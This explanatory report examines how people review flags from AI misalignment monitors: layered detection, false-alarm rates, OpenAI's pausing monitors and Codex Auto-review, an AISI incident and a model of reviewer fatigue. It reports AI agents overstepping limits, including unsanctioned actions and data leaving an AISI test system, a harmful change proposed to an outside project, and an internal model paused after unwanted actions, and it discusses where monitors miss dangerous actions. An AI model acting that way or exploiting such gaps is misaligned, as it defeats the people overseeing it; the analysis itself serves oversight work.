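By October, the system had four automated layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity, rather than its text, for warning signs. Next come a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which people respond.

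Suppose each layer passes on 95% of the dangerous cases it receives and 10% of the safe ones. If the layers' errors are independent, 81 of the 100 dangerous actions in the million-action example would reach a person, along with about 100 safe ones. Precision would be 45%, up from 0.9% with the single monitor. Reviewing the single monitor's 10,089 flags for ten seconds each would take 28 hours. With layers, the same 28 hours would allow about nine minutes per case.

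Higher precision also gives reviewers more reason to look. In the diffusion model, the ideal starting point for a reviewer who minds both kinds of error equally would be only 0.1 units toward "approve", down from 2.36, and approving everything without looking would no longer be sensible.

However, 19 dangerous actions would never reach a reviewer, compared with ten under the single monitor. Real layers also probably share some weaknesses. If one layer flags a harmless session, the next is likely to flag it too, so more than 100 false alarms would get through.

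A completed investigation gives the reviewer more context than a flag alone, but it may also give them a conclusion before they have seen the evidence. A reviewer could write down a first judgment before opening the investigator's conclusion, as Swaroop and colleagues had some participants do. This would take longer, but at seven alerts a day there should be time.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, warn that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight that developers have handed to AI. A reviewer who sees only the cases that every layer of monitoring passes on can correct false alarms but cannot notice the cases that the monitors missed.

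Audits could help find the dangerous actions that the system misses, and OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods for evaluating it. So few of these actions remain that a small random sample would rarely include one. Auditors would probably find more by concentrating on cases that a layer almost escalated.

### When the flag goes to the user

Some of OpenAI's monitors send the case to the person who gave the agent its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one built for an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had paused access to the model after it took unwanted actions. The new monitor follows the whole session and can pause the session and alert the user. If the user decides the alert was a false alarm, they can let the model continue.

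The monitor follows the whole session because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something the user wouldn't approve. The user therefore can't judge the flag from the last command alone. They know what they asked for, which a security team might not, but if they return to the session after a day, they have a lot to catch up on. Unlike an air traffic controller relieving a colleague, they haven't spent time watching the work before taking over. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect the model's actions in these sessions.

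Pausing is a good default because the model does no further damage while the user reads. But as with ordinary permission prompts, the user making the decision is also waiting for the work.

The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. That is possible if the monitor has become better at distinguishing dangerous sessions from safe ones, since only raising the threshold for a flag would also make it miss more. The company doesn't give a false-alarm rate before or after the change, or the share of pauses that users overruled. It replayed a small set of earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions. It judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The replay didn't test what users do after a pause.

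In September, OpenAI extended monitoring to all external uses of its GPT-6 Astra model that involve tools, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Safer agents can make the reviewer's job harder because a larger share of flags may be false alarms. If the million actions included 50 dangerous ones instead of 100 and the monitor raised as many false alarms as before, precision would fall from 0.9% to about 0.45%.

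Outside customers may get very little information with a flag. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, the initial notification contains only an identification number. The customer's software uses this number to look up the alert, which identifies the affected request and has a category of concern, though the category can be blank, for instance when the customer has arranged for OpenAI not to keep its data. The customer gets no transcript or full investigation report, so someone has to find the agent's actions in the customer's own records and compare them with what the agent was supposed to do.

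In some cases, the system automatically blocks the conversation, and there is no general way to resume it. The reviewer can then take their time, though a false alarm interrupts the customer's work. In other cases, the system can only send an alert, and the agent carries on unless the customer stops it. The longer the reviewer spends looking through records, the more time the agent has to act.

In its guide, OpenAI warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor flags it, and that an alert marked "paused" doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. A reviewer who takes "paused" literally might investigate the cause before checking whether anything is still running. OpenAI also tells customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions, because the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

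*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to document what an agent may do and who supervises it. The paper argues that when agents work alone and ask for help if they are uncertain, the risk lies in the handoff to a person. A bank's claim about how independently its agent works would fail if approval logs showed that people accepted actions by reflex.

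The test is useful, but even a perfect reviewer may approve nearly everything, so the logs would also need to record whether people examined the evidence.

### From alert to action

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published response times for one real incident. On July 28, 2026, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a system it was using to test AI agents' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. In the same incident, a maintainer of an outside software project caught a harmful change that an agent had proposed and refused to approve it.

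AISI stopped the related tests before it had worked out everything the agents had done. Over the following hours and days, staff examined all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading, and found unsanctioned actions in ten. Knight Capital's staff instead searched for the fault while the router kept trading. AISI's decision was easier, since stopping a test is far less disruptive than disconnecting a broker from the market.

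The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, three days before the alert, so the longer delay came before anyone had a flag to review. AISI says that its general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic after the fact, and that real-time monitoring of the test could have caught the behavior sooner. An earlier alert might have saved days, while halving the response time would have saved half an hour at most.

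One serious incident is also a poor guide to how quickly staff answer ordinary alerts. Neither AISI's account nor OpenAI's July post gives the usual time before a person first looks at a flag, the share of flags that people confirm, or how often two reviewers of the same case disagree. In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behavior with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Such reports can show what went wrong and how people responded, but not what share of flags were real, because they leave out false alarms.

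A monitoring team could collect these figures fairly easily by recording when each alert arrived, when somebody opened it and what they decided, and by arranging blind second reviews of a sample.

### From 10,000 actions to three questions

Auto-review, a separate agent that can answer permission requests from OpenAI's Codex on users' behalf, shows how much an automated filter can reduce people's work. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs permission for anything else, such as most internet connections. Trębacz and colleagues give an example based on use inside OpenAI in April 2026.

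| What happened to the action | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| It ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved it | 713 |
| Auto-review refused it, and Codex found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| Auto-review refused it, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have required the user to answer 720 requests, which would take two hours at ten seconds each. Auto-review left only three cases, so the user could spend 40 minutes on each in the same time. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and say that the ratios depend on the kind of work and the sandbox's settings.

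The four refusals that never reached the user also matter. When a person can only approve or stop the work, a false alarm can seriously disrupt it. But Codex receives the reason for the refusal and often finds another route, so some false alarms take a little of the agent's time and none of the user's. The three cases left for the user are therefore more likely to involve something the task needs. A user might be right to approve all of them, but Trębacz and colleagues don't say what users decided.

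Nobody looks at the 713 approved actions before they run. Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, for example by deleting data irreversibly. If it caught the same share in real use and all seven refusals were correct, it would have approved slightly less than one harmful action on average. If most of the refusals were mistakes, that number would be lower. But real cases may be harder than artificial ones, and the estimate leaves out any harm inside the sandbox.

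Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on a sample of real requests from March that users had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them, so it disagreed with roughly one approval in 110. The researchers don't report who was right. Users' approvals are a doubtful standard, given that Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Some of the disagreements may have been needless refusals, and others may have been users' mistakes that Auto-review would have caught.

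### A model of limited attention

Emre Turan, the independent researcher who wrote *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled what happens when a filter sends people too many cases. The simulation uses 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which Turan labeled as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Rules or an AI model give each action a risk score, and a person reviews every action above a threshold. The chance that the person correctly stops a dangerous action depends on how many reviews they have done:

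r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. When C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 70% at the 40th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass when everything is escalated |
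|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the filter escalates too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through without review. If it escalates too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time a dangerous one arrives. The percentages are high because Turan chose difficult actions that the filter judged poorly, and the model is meant to show how the tradeoff works rather than give a realistic miss rate.

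The order of the cases matters a great deal. Even a worn-out reviewer stops a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, while nobody stops those the filter lets through. Escalating an extra action can therefore do harm only by leaving the reviewer less attention for later cases. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end would never let more danger through in this model. A team reviewing finished sessions can start with the most severe cases, but a user answering permission prompts can't sort them first, because the agent can't continue until each prompt is answered.

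Turan assumed the decline in reliability without measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from this assumption. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer and doesn't include breaks that let the reviewer recover. Anthropic's testers did get worse after many prompts, but they were far from perfect even near the start. The reviewers in Turan's paper who agreed only moderately about which actions were risky were three AI personas, told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance.

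Air traffic controllers' performance may not follow Turan's curve, since Wickens and colleagues found that controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded to true ones no more slowly and no less often. The curve is more plausible for someone who sees only flags and has to work out each case from the beginning than for a controller who is already watching the traffic.

The model also has no penalty for too little work, so a reviewer with a capacity of 25 and seven alerts a day would never make a mistake if they started fresh each morning. Real reviewers with so few cases may get out of practice or stop expecting to find anything. Turan proposes measuring real reviewers' decline. Such a study would be more useful to a monitoring team if it also varied how often reviewers saw a dangerous case.
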